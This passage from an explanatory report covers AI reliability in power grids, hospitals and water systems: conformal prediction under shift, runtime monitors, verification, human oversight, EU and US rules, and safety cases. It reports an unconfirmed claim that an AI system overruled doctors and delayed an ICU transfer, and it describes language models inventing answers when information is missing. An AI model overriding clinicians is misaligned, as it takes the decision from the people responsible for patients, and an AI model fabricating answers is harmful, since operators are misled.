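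The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that an AI failure caused this death. The platform's records might settle much of the dispute if they show each score, each doctor's rating and any attempt to change the priority. Investigators could also re-enter the patient's data, raise one measure of severity at a time and see whether the score changes.

### What published incidents leave out

Incident databases share the weaknesses of the news reports they use. OECD's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI System Delays ICU Transfer* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, states as fact that an AI system overruled doctors and contributed to the woman's death. The AI Incident Database's entry attributes these claims to the family. The evidence does not support counting the OECD entry as a confirmed AI failure.

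The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a near miss with a hospital's sepsis alert under the date of a February 2026 news report, although it happened "a few years" earlier. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore partly reflect when journalists wrote about them.

Companies also control much of the information about failures. At a conference with the regulator in January 2026, Waymo said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It claimed that its data on stops were confidential, even though thousands of people could see the failure from the street. Three weeks later it released the total but reserved the right to keep such data secret in future. Zillow disclosed its losses as a listed company, but a utility that overrides a bad AI plan before it takes effect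 may have no reason to tell anyone.

Specialists learn of some failures that the public doesn't. According to HIT Consultant, the patient-safety organization ECRI now accepts reports of AI incidents through a confidential channel that it has run for medical technology since 1972. Its engineers investigate each report and issue an alert if they find a wider risk. Confidentiality may encourage hospitals to report, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the cases.

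Published incidents can show how systems fail, but not how often. Suppose that in one year robotaxis block streets 20 times and AI planning tools make 1,000 serious errors in control rooms. If journalists report half of the blocked streets and 1 percent of the control-room errors, a database will list ten of each. The two problems would look equally common, although the control-room errors occurred 50 times as often. Even a complete count would give a failure rate only when divided by the number of trips or plans, as with the disengagements of self-driving cars.

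## What should happen when a system meets a case it cannot handle?

A system that fails on some cases can still be safe to use if an operator or a program notices those cases and responds safely. Either step can go wrong. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars recognized most of the dark traffic signals and asked for help, but too few people were available to answer. A model that gives an ordinary-looking forecast in a record heat wave fails at the first step, because nobody learns that the case is unusual.

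### Putting a range around a forecast

Conformal prediction adds a range to a forecast, based on the model's past errors. It works with any forecasting model. For example, the city's operator could ask for a range that contains the actual demand on 90 percent of days.

1. Collect the model's errors on days that weren't in its training data. On 19 such days, the errors in MW, from smallest to largest, were 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15.
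2. Take a high quantile of these errors. With m errors and an allowed miss rate of α, this is the error in place (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18th place, or 12 MW.
3. Widen the forecast by that amount. A forecast of 150 MW becomes a range from 138 to 162 MW.

If tomorrow is like the 19 past days, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when ranked with theirs. So tomorrow's error has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no more than 12 MW.

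That assumption fails in a heat wave. Suppose the model learned from milder summers and forecasts 160 MW, with a range of 148 to 172 MW, on a day when demand reaches 185 MW. The operator concludes that the city's 180 MW of supply will be enough, and 5 MW of demand goes unserved.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5 days in 100 fall in heat waves, the range can miss on all five, miss on five ordinary days, and still meet its 90 percent target. *Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) reports on a wind power model whose ranges contained the true output 90.2 percent of the time overall, but only 54.7 percent in a selection of 24-hour windows. The researchers picked those windows to illustrate the problem, so the lower figure shows how far coverage can fall in a day but doesn't measure how often that happens.

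### How far coverage falls in new conditions

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the predicted range. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured coverage for 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of 95 percent. In the hardest tests, they trained each model under one set of conditions and tested it under another. For example, they trained models of a power plant's output on the coolest three quarters of hours and tested them on the hottest quarter.

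Under familiar conditions, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of cases in every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always give a range. The table shows four of these 11 methods.

| Method | Coverage, familiar conditions (%) | Coverage, new conditions (%) | Width in new conditions (% of the spread of all outcomes) |
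|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 96 | 48 | 22 |
| Five neural networks combined | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 70 | 56 |
| Gaussian process with conformal prediction | 96 | 75 | 67 |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predicted ranges usually widen as a case gets further from the training data. This extra width is much of the reason its ranges contain the true outcome more often. On one dataset about ship engines, a Gaussian process with default settings gave ranges that contained every true outcome, but they were twice as wide as the spread of all the outcomes, which is too wide for an operator to plan reserves around.

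Standard conformal prediction did badly partly because it used a model built from decision trees, which give the same answer for every input beyond the range of their training data. In one test, tree models were trained on buildings with a glazing area of up to 25 percent. For buildings at 40 percent, two of them still predicted the heating load for 25 percent, 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, when the true average was 25.4. The tree models' predicted ranges contained the true value in only 2 to 4 percent of these cases. Similarly, a tree model trained on days up to 36 °C would forecast the same demand at 42 °C as at 36 °C.

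Supply-chain models had similar trouble during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models on business records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020. The models predicted details of orders, such as the payment terms, by giving a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90 percent of the time. On three of eight tasks, the share of sets that contained the right answer fell to between 12 and 22 percent. On another, it stayed at 99.9 percent.

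In *SteelAgent* (2026), predicted ranges for the strength of steel were meant to contain the true value in 90 percent of cases, but did so in only 37.6 percent of cases from a data source the model hadn't seen. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in forecasts of weather extremes.

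### Repairing the ranges

A program can adjust the range as actual demand figures come in. Adaptive conformal inference changes the allowed miss rate after every forecast:

new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if demand fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10 percent and γ = 0.05, a miss cuts α from 10 to 5.5 percent, which widens the next range. Each hit raises α by half a percentage point, so nine hits undo one miss.

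This method has a guarantee that holds however conditions change. According to the formula that Sanchela and Anand cite, the miss rate over t forecasts stays within (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γt) of the target, where α₁ is the starting value. In the example, this comes to 19/t. Over 1,900 hourly forecasts, or about 79 days, the miss rate is within one percentage point of the target. Over a 24-hour blackout, the gap can reach 79 points, so the ranges could miss in 89 percent of the hours without violating the guarantee.

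Sanchela and Anand's own version adjusts more strongly when misses come close together. It improved coverage within short windows on nine energy datasets, but it still adjusts only after a miss.

The adjusted ranges can also become too wide to use. In the supply-chain test, the adaptive method raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points. But on one of those tasks, which had 459 possible sales groups, the model's answers listed 74 to 89 percent of the groups.

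Another repair gives more weight to past errors from conditions like the present ones, but it helps little when there are few such errors. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains* (2026) reports that coverage fell from 95 to 70.1 percent when the air got hotter and the driving pattern changed. Reweighting recovered only about 2.3 points.

The weighted method that Lawal and colleagues tested gives no range when it has too little relevant data. It gave none for 95 percent of the power plant's hottest hours, and its ranges contained the true value in 93 percent of the rest. Giving no range is sensible, but it leaves the operator without a forecast in most of the hours that matter. The ranges it does give can also be wrong: on a dataset about the strength of old concrete, it gave a range for 3 percent of cases, and only two thirds of those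 ranges contained the true value.

Some newer methods are designed to stay reliable under changes that the developer describes in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, guarantees coverage for a chosen class of changes. This could help with a foreseeable change, such as more summer days above 35 °C, but the guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside that class.

Lawal and colleagues conclude that nothing learned only from old conditions can guarantee coverage under new ones. The missing information has to come from physical laws or new measurements, and the system should decline to predict if it has neither. They also found that adjusting a model's settings on old data improved its prediction ranges on similar data but did not consistently help under the hardest shifts.

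### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

If five models forecast 150, 151, 149, 150 and 152 MW, an operator has more reason to trust them than if their forecasts range from 140 to 175 MW. In Lawal and colleagues' tests, the five combined neural networks disagreed more where their errors were larger, with a typical correlation of 0.65 under the hardest shifts. But they didn't disagree enough, so their ranges covered only 60 percent of cases. Disagreement can help an operator decide which forecasts to check first, but agreement doesn't show that a forecast is safe. Models trained on the same history can all be wrong in the same direction, as the AI weather models were when they missed the same records.

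A range check is simpler. The developer records the lowest and highest value of each input during testing, and a program warns when a new value falls outside that range. For the city, the tested ranges might be 90 to 165 MW for demand and −5 to 36 °C for temperature. This check would detect the record heat wave, but it would miss the day with fairly high demand and a warm river if each value was within its own range, so it should also cover important combinations of inputs.

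Even a perfect check on inputs can't detect a change in how they relate to the outcome. Lawal and colleagues trained models to correct a cheap air-quality sensor in an Italian city, using data from before December 2004. For each input, at most 1.6 percent of later readings lay outside the earlier range. But winter weather and sensor aging had changed what a given reading meant. In each month from December to March, the Gaussian process's prediction intervals contained the true value only 69 to 74 percent of the time. A utility can detect this kind of change only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

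Operators also can't tell from a warning that the data have changed how much the change matters. In the supply-chain study, standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, though only three had a severe loss of coverage. Lee found that a model's dependence on its most important input was a better clue. Two of the three worst models relied mainly on the order's document number, and almost none of the old numbers appeared in the later data. This clue raised two false alarms among the eight tasks and worked much less well for neural networks than for the tree-based models in the main test.

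### Does a language model know when it is wrong?

An operator can ask a language model how confident it is, but the reported confidence helps only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success has the higher confidence. Suppose an agent reports confidence of 90 and 80 on two tasks it gets right, and 85 and 60 on two it gets wrong. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75, compared with an expected 0.5 for random confidence.

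In the earlier results, some of the newest agents got worse at this on general-assistant tasks, so an operator can't rely on their confidence to decide which answers don't need checking.

Language models also tend to answer when they should say that information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested this on 20 datasets, with questions that leave out a necessary fact, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Leading models struggled on most of the datasets. They almost always declined questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never declined the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a set of clinical cases. Hospitals would need models that recognize when patient data are missing, since this is a more common problem there than unsolved scientific questions.

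Newer models still have trouble recognizing when to decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 questions about Arctic science, with high reasoning effort and an explicit option to decline. When the researchers removed the correct answers and asked again, the share of questions the models declined rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Even with the correct answers available, that share ranged from 0 to 63 percent across models. A model that declines often may therefore do so whether or not a correct answer is available.

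Models probably answer questions they can't handle partly because of their training. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites research showing that training for helpfulness makes models less likely to refuse, even when a question has no answer. The paper also found that a model's behavior on made-up concepts is a good guide to its behavior on rare real ones. A utility could therefore test its planning assistant by asking for the setting of a relay that doesn't exist and checking whether the assistant invents one.

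A test with matched questions would be even more useful. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes one necessary example from a language puzzle, so each unsolvable puzzle has a solvable version to compare it with. For the city, a tester could ask whether 150 MW of demand is safe after the loss of unit A, once with unit B's capacity stated and once with it omitted. A good assistant answers the first version and asks for the missing number in the second.

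### Letting a simple controller take over

Runtime assurance protects a system even when its AI doesn't notice that a case is unusual. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller designed for dangerous situations, and a monitor that chooses between them. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have applied this design to flight control and spacecraft.

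In the city, it could work like this:

1. The AI proposes running unit A at 100 MW and unit B at 50 MW, with no reserve.
2. The monitor simulates the loss of A and finds that 70 MW would go unserved.
3. It rejects the plan and switches to a fixed rule that keeps the 70 MW reserve unit running.

The monitor can catch a bad plan without information about why the AI proposed it, but it needs correct data. If a frozen meter shows 120 MW when demand is 150 MW, the monitor may make the same mistake as the AI and approve the bad plan. Similarly, the backup shouldn't be a second copy of the AI, because copies can share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

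*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a version of this on a simulated 14-bus grid. An AI controller tried to keep the grid running for 200 steps after a forced line outage. A monitor simulated each action one step ahead and blocked any that would overload a line.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading (% of limit) | Actions blocked per run |
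|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 121 | 0 |
| AI with monitor | 158 | 114 | 23.6 |
| Two-level AI with monitor | 200 | 85 | 0.25 |

The monitor tripled survival time, but lines still went over their limits. According to the paper's appendix, the monitor replaced a blocked action with no action, which can't relieve an overload that the outage has already caused. The best result came from an AI that rarely proposed anything the monitor had to block. On a larger grid, the AI alone also survived all 200 steps, so the monitor helped mainly under stress. The paper still contains a note about replacing its figures, so somebody should repeat the experiment before a utility relies on these numbers.

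A plan can also pass every immediate check and still cause problems later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checks focus on dangers such as the next collision rather than on whether the vehicle can still finish its task. A reservoir manager would similarly need to check further ahead, because a water release that is safe in June may leave too little for August.

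The backup also has limits. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the AI can have only as much freedom as the backup's proven safe region allows. If engineers can prove the backup safe only in mild conditions, the monitor has to take control from the AI early. When demand reaches 190 MW, no controller can supply the whole city. The backup then needs a list, prepared in advance, of which customers to cut off first, so that households with ventilators keep their power.

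### Proving the worst case for a small network

Engineers can sometimes prove a limit on how badly a neural network can fail, instead of checking each output. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* for networks that approximate the cheapest way to run a grid. Such a proof covers every combination of inputs within stated limits, including the worst case, which testing many random cases can miss.

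Suppose a tiny neural network sets unit B's output to max(0, d − 100), where d is demand, and assigns the rest to unit A. As demand rises from 120 to 160 MW, B's output rises equally, from 20 to 60 MW, so A always produces 100 MW, which is within its limit of 100. A crude calculation ignores this link and subtracts B's smallest output from the largest demand, which gives an upper bound for A of 160 − 20 = 140 MW and makes the network look unsafe. Better tools keep track of such links by bounding each part of the network with linear functions of the input. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

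Giraud and colleagues also used quick versions of these bounds during training, to penalize a network for its worst possible error. In networks that predict generator settings, this cut the worst violation of the generators' power limits by at least 55 percent. The worst voltage violation at a generator was zero on the 118-bus grid. On the other grids, the proof only showed that it was at most 10 percent of the normal voltage, and a violation of that size could still be serious.

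These guarantees cover demand between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal level. If a heat wave pushed demand to 105 percent, they would no longer apply, so the network would still need a check that demand is within the covered range.

The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each, for grids of up to 793 buses. Exact proofs quickly get harder as networks grow, because each neuron of this type can be on or off, and in the worst case every extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. Faster methods give bounds that may be too loose to prove anything about a deep network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Giraud and colleagues used the competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

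Large language models pose a further difficulty because nobody has a formula for every safe answer to an operator's question, whereas a generator limit is a number. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime checks where complete verification is not feasible. For a planning agent, checking each plan with a solver is much easier than proving properties of the language model that wrote it.

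### When the system asks a person

Pan and colleagues argue that it should count as a success when a system recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That works only if the person checks the case properly. They describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. They list automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, as one possible cause of failure.

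Suppose an AI planner makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 plans, and a careful reviewer catches 90 percent of them. Then 1 in 1,000 plans gets through with a dangerous error. If months of good plans make the reviewer less careful and the catch rate falls to 50 percent, that rises to 1 in 200. A utility could measure the catch rate in a training simulator by planting faulty plans among good ones. It should also give the same cases to staff without the AI's advice, to see whether the advice makes staff miss more errors.

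Even careful reviewers can run out of time when many systems need help at once. If 100 systems each need 3 minutes of help at the same moment, five people would take an hour to help them all, and the last systems would wait 57 minutes. Helping all 100 within 15 minutes would take 20 people. But if each system needed help once a day at scattered times, the work would average 12.5 minutes an hour, and one person could usually cope. So even where the law requires human oversight, each system needs a safe way to keep running until somebody is free.

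### False alarms and missed dangers

A more sensitive check catches more dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 8,760 hourly plans in a year are dangerous. Each alarm costs $500 in staff time and spare generation, and each missed danger costs $500,000. A sensitive check catches 9 of the 10 and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the safe plans, while a less sensitive one catches 6 and raises false alarms on 0.5 percent.

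| Check | Alarms | Dangers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 4 | $2,025,000 |
| Sensitive | 184 | 1 | $592,000 |
| Sensitive, but staff dismiss a third of the real alarms | 184 | 4 | $2,092,000 |

The sensitive check is much cheaper as long as people act on its alarms. But only about 1 in 20 alarms is real, so staff may start to dismiss them. If they dismiss a third of the real ones, the check is no longer cheaper. An automatic response, such as starting the reserve unit, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone believing the alarm. Staff can then concentrate on the alarms that have no safe automatic response.

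## What must be shown before AI is used for such decisions?

Backups and alarms reduce the harm from an AI system's mistakes, but someone still has to decide whether the system is reliable enough to use. For now, that is mostly up to the operator. The European Union has passed binding rules for AI in energy, water and emergency care, but the main duties don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, federal agencies have mostly published nonbinding advice.

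### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are listed in Annex III. Two entries matter most for resource decisions. One covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that their failure could endanger people's lives and health. The other covers systems that sort emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances and fire engines, or triage emergency patients. Ordinary supply chains aren't on the list, so an agent that orders stock for a distributor usually doesn't count as high-risk.

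The company that develops a high-risk system has three duties that bear on rare cases:

- **Risk management.** It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. It has to keep doing this for as long as the system is in use.
- **Robustness.** It must make the system as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its surroundings. Backup plans are one accepted way to do this.
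- **Human oversight.** It must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, and override or stop it.

The utility or hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days of finding out.

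The Act doesn't specify how rare a failure has to be. A developer could choose a threshold of one missed contingency in 100 years or one in 10,000, but would have to justify the choice. Technical standards are supposed to make such duties more concrete, and a developer that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the matching duty. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard so far, on quality management.

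Developers of infrastructure systems will also mostly assess their own compliance. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Software that is also a regulated product, such as a medical device, may need an outside assessment under other rules.

The same regulation moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could install a planning tool in 2029 without the new duties applying, as long as the developer first sold the tool before the deadline and hasn't significantly changed its design since. Tools built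 on language models may lose this exemption, because developers often replace those models.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Because of the delay, an operator choosing a tool this year has to get any evidence about rare failures from its own tests or by demanding it from the supplier.

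### Does a tool that only advises count?

Suppose a tool proposes a schedule for the city's generators and a person approves it. Whether the Act treats the tool as high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. Under the definition the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Tools used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or user assistance don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

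The table applies this to five tools. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to settle the doubtful cases.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes up a finished grid study | Probably not | It has little influence on the decision |
| Finds the cheapest schedule, which other software checks against every contingency | Probably not | Its purpose is to save money, and a bad schedule should fail the check |
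| Finds the cheapest schedule, with only a person's approval | Unclear | A bad schedule could cause a blackout if the person misses the fault |
| Finds the outages that operators should guard against | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Ranks emergency patients for treatment | Almost certainly | The Act lists emergency triage by name |

The unclear case depends on how well staff can check a plan before approving it. A developer could argue that its tool endangers nobody because a person makes the decision, but this argument is weak if staff have two minutes to review a plan with thousands of numbers. The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A developer that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and show it to authorities on request. If staff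 accept 99 percent of a tool's plans unchanged, it would be hard to claim that the tool has no material influence.

The original Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. By that description, software that detects bad schedules is a safety component, while the software that writes the schedules may not be, even though a mistake by either could cause the same blackout. An operator should therefore base how much it tests a tool on the harm a mistake could do, whatever the tool's legal category.

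### Rules and advice in the United States

Some American rules apply to operators regardless of what software they use. Under NERC's reliability standards, for example, a transmission operator must assess the state of its grid, including possible contingencies, at least every 30 minutes. An operator whose AI missed an outage would still be responsible for the assessment. But these standards don't set a maximum failure rate for the AI.

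NERC also published a white paper in 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. It is guidance rather than a standard, and it predates almost all the agents whose test results appear above.

NIST is writing a more specific sector guide, called a profile, for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile will cover testing, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, which means losing performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One example is a plant monitor that checks for changes "outside verified regions of validity", much like the range check on inputs described earlier. The note doesn't specify how many tests such a feature should pass. Its web page, last updated in April 2026, has a mailing list but no draft of the profile. The framework that the profile builds on is voluntary.

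In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, build in ways to fail safely, and avoid letting language models make safety decisions. The grid tests support a similar arrangement, in which an agent sets up a study and fixed software checks the outages.

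New York has gone beyond advice, but only to collect information. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report twice a year on how they use AI. Utilities must also state whether each use involves classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The first reports were due within 60 days. The audit covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

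An inventory like this could fix one weakness of incident databases, which count failures but don't record how many systems are in use. If ten utilities run the same outage model and three report the same fault, regulators would know that 30 percent of its users had reported it. They would also see when many utilities depend on one supplier, where a single fault could affect them all. The inventory would not show that any system is safe.

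### What functional-safety standards require

Engineers had rules for safety-critical software long before these AI rules. The best known is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It works roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the hazards and estimate how often each would cause harm without protection.
2. They set a tolerable rate of harm and work out how much protection that requires.
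3. They assign the protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4.
4. They design, document and test it using methods the standard recommends for that level.

Suppose that once every ten years, pressure in a water main rises high enough to burst the pipe. If the utility can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years, the automatic valve protecting the pipe may fail on at most 1 in 500 of these occasions. That failure rate falls within level 2, which covers rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Level 4, the strictest, requires a rate below 1 in 10,000.

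Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware from records of how parts wear out. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so the standard relies heavily on how developers write and check it. They write down what each part should do, trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code.

Learned models fit this process badly. A demand forecaster learns from data what to do at 42 °C, so nobody writes a rule for it. Reviewers learn almost nothing about a neural network's forecasts from reading its code, because the forecasts depend on millions of numbers set in training. Common measures of test coverage, such as whether tests have run every line of a program, also lose their meaning, because a single input can run every line of a simple neural network. Retraining can change all of a network's numbers at once, so engineers can't limit retesting to the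 part that changed.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The standard was written for an earlier generation of AI and offers little help with testing a modern model.

A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), addresses AI directly. It sorts systems by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology and by how directly the AI affects the safety function. An AI that opens a valve needs much stronger evidence than one that schedules the valve's maintenance. When existing methods don't fit, developers can compensate, for example by having a simple non-AI system supervise the model, as in runtime assurance. Technical reports can't impose requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up, TS 22440, that is meant to do so.

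### How a safety case works

There is no accepted method for showing that learned models are safe enough to use, but developers can make the argument for each system separately in a safety case. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, which killed 167 people. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend a similar reliability case for AI.

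For the city's planning tool, the main claim might be that using the tool adds less than 0.4 percent a year to the chance of a missed contingency. That claim rests on several smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely proposes a plan that fails after a listed outage | A long simulation | The simulator leaves out the gas pipeline that two units share |
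| The list of outages is complete enough | Searches for failures, near-miss records and engineers' own lists | A past incident isn't on the list |
| A monitor stops most of the remaining bad plans | Tests with deliberately faulty plans | The planted faults are easier to spot than real ones |
| Staff can run the grid without the tool | Drills with the tool switched off | All the drills took place on quiet days |

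In its safety case, the utility has to explain why a good result in the simulator should hold for the real grid, and this argument is easy to neglect. The utility might show that the simulator reproduces the grid's last 20 serious incidents, including the order in which equipment failed.

A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A utility can reduce this risk by paying an independent team to look for evidence against the claim, and by recording in advance what result would stop the deployment.

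### Working out how much evidence is enough

The 0.4 percent in the city's claim comes from a simple calculation. Suppose the tool saves $200,000 a year and a missed contingency costs $50 million. If the tool adds probability p to the yearly chance of a miss, its expected benefit is:

$200,000 − p × $50,000,000.

This reaches zero at p = 0.004, or 0.4 percent a year. By the rule of three, a bound that low takes about 750 simulated years without a failure. The number of years rises in proportion to the cost of a miss:

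| Cost of a missed contingency | Break-even probability per year | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | 150 |
| $50 million | 0.4% | 750 |
| $500 million | 0.04% | 7,500 |

At the break-even point the utility gains nothing on average, so it should aim for a lower bound. To be confident of keeping at least half of the savings, it needs a bound of 0.2 percent, which takes 1,500 clean years. It may want an even lower bound if a miss could kill people or bankrupt the utility, since small yearly savings don't make up for either.

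The result also depends on the simulator. Suppose it leaves out the causes of half of all missed contingencies. The 750 clean years then put an upper limit of 0.4 percent a year on only the other half, and the true rate of misses could be 0.8 percent. At that rate, misses would cost an average of $400,000 a year, twice what the tool saves. Running the simulator for longer wouldn't reveal the problem.

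In a trial on the real grid, the tool could run alongside the staff for a year without its plans taking effect. Engineers can compare thousands of its inputs and plans with what the simulator produced, and may find frozen meters, missing data or hidden rules that the simulator lacks. However, one year without failures would provide almost no evidence about a rate of 0.4 percent.

A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. If it catches at least 90 percent of the tool's bad plans, the tool can produce ten times as many, or 4 percent a year, and still meet the same limit. It takes about 75 years without a bad plan to show that the tool stays within that rate, and about 30 planted faults, all caught, to show that the monitor misses fewer than 10 percent. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent. This reduction in testing is justified only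 if the planted faults resemble the tool's own mistakes and the monitor doesn't depend on the same bad data as the tool.

### Comparing the tool with current practice

Requiring zero failures can rule out a tool that would make the grid safer, because people miss contingencies too. The break-even calculation concerns only how much the tool adds to the existing probability of failure. A fair test compares the tool with staff, working as they do now, on the same simulated years.

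Suppose that in 3,000 simulated years both miss the same 12 contingencies, the tool alone misses another 6 and the staff alone miss another 15. The tool's rate is 18/3,000, or 0.6 percent a year, and the staff's is 27/3,000, or 0.9 percent. The estimated change in risk is:

(6 − 15) / 3,000 = −0.3 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference in failure rates is about √(6 + 15) / 3,000, or 0.15 percentage points, so the 95 percent upper bound is about −0.05 points. The tool is therefore probably safer than the staff, although it failed 18 times and would almost certainly not have passed the test of 750 years without a failure.

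Staff performance is hard to measure. Staff can't work through 3,000 simulated years, and even one hard day from each year would mean 3,000 exercises. A utility could use a few hundred of the hardest days and weight the results, but staff may behave differently in an exercise than in a real emergency. Few operators have measured this, so claims that AI is safer than current practice are usually as poorly supported as claims that it is more dangerous.

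### The costs of moving too fast and of waiting

*Load-Bearing*, a paper published on 3 December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a US research organization, argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper recommends building in resilience now, because changes will become much more expensive once operators depend on AI.

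Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI in turn depends on power, water and telecommunications. This creates an edge case in which a blackout could cut a grid operator off from a planning agent in a distant data center when the agent is most needed. The comparison with the internet doesn't show how often AI will fail, but it is a good reason to test what happens when the AI is unavailable.

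The argument against waiting is that delay can also harm people. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study for the research organization RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled the introduction of self-driving cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Hospitals and utilities could face the same choice with AI. Rory Christian, the chairman of New York's regulators, said that some of the utilities' work with AI had already benefited residents, The News International reports.

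The RAND argument assumes the system is already safer than people, which is the fact in doubt when failures are rare. Suppose the city's tool is equally likely to be good or bad. The good version lowers the yearly chance of a miss from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which is worth $150,000 a year on top of the $200,000 in savings. The bad version raises the chance to 1.9 percent, which costs $500,000 a year and leaves a net loss of $300,000 after the savings.

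| Decision | If the tool is good | If the tool is bad | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Use it untested | $350,000 | −$300,000 | $25,000 |
| Test it, then use it only if it is good | $350,000 | $0 | $175,000 |

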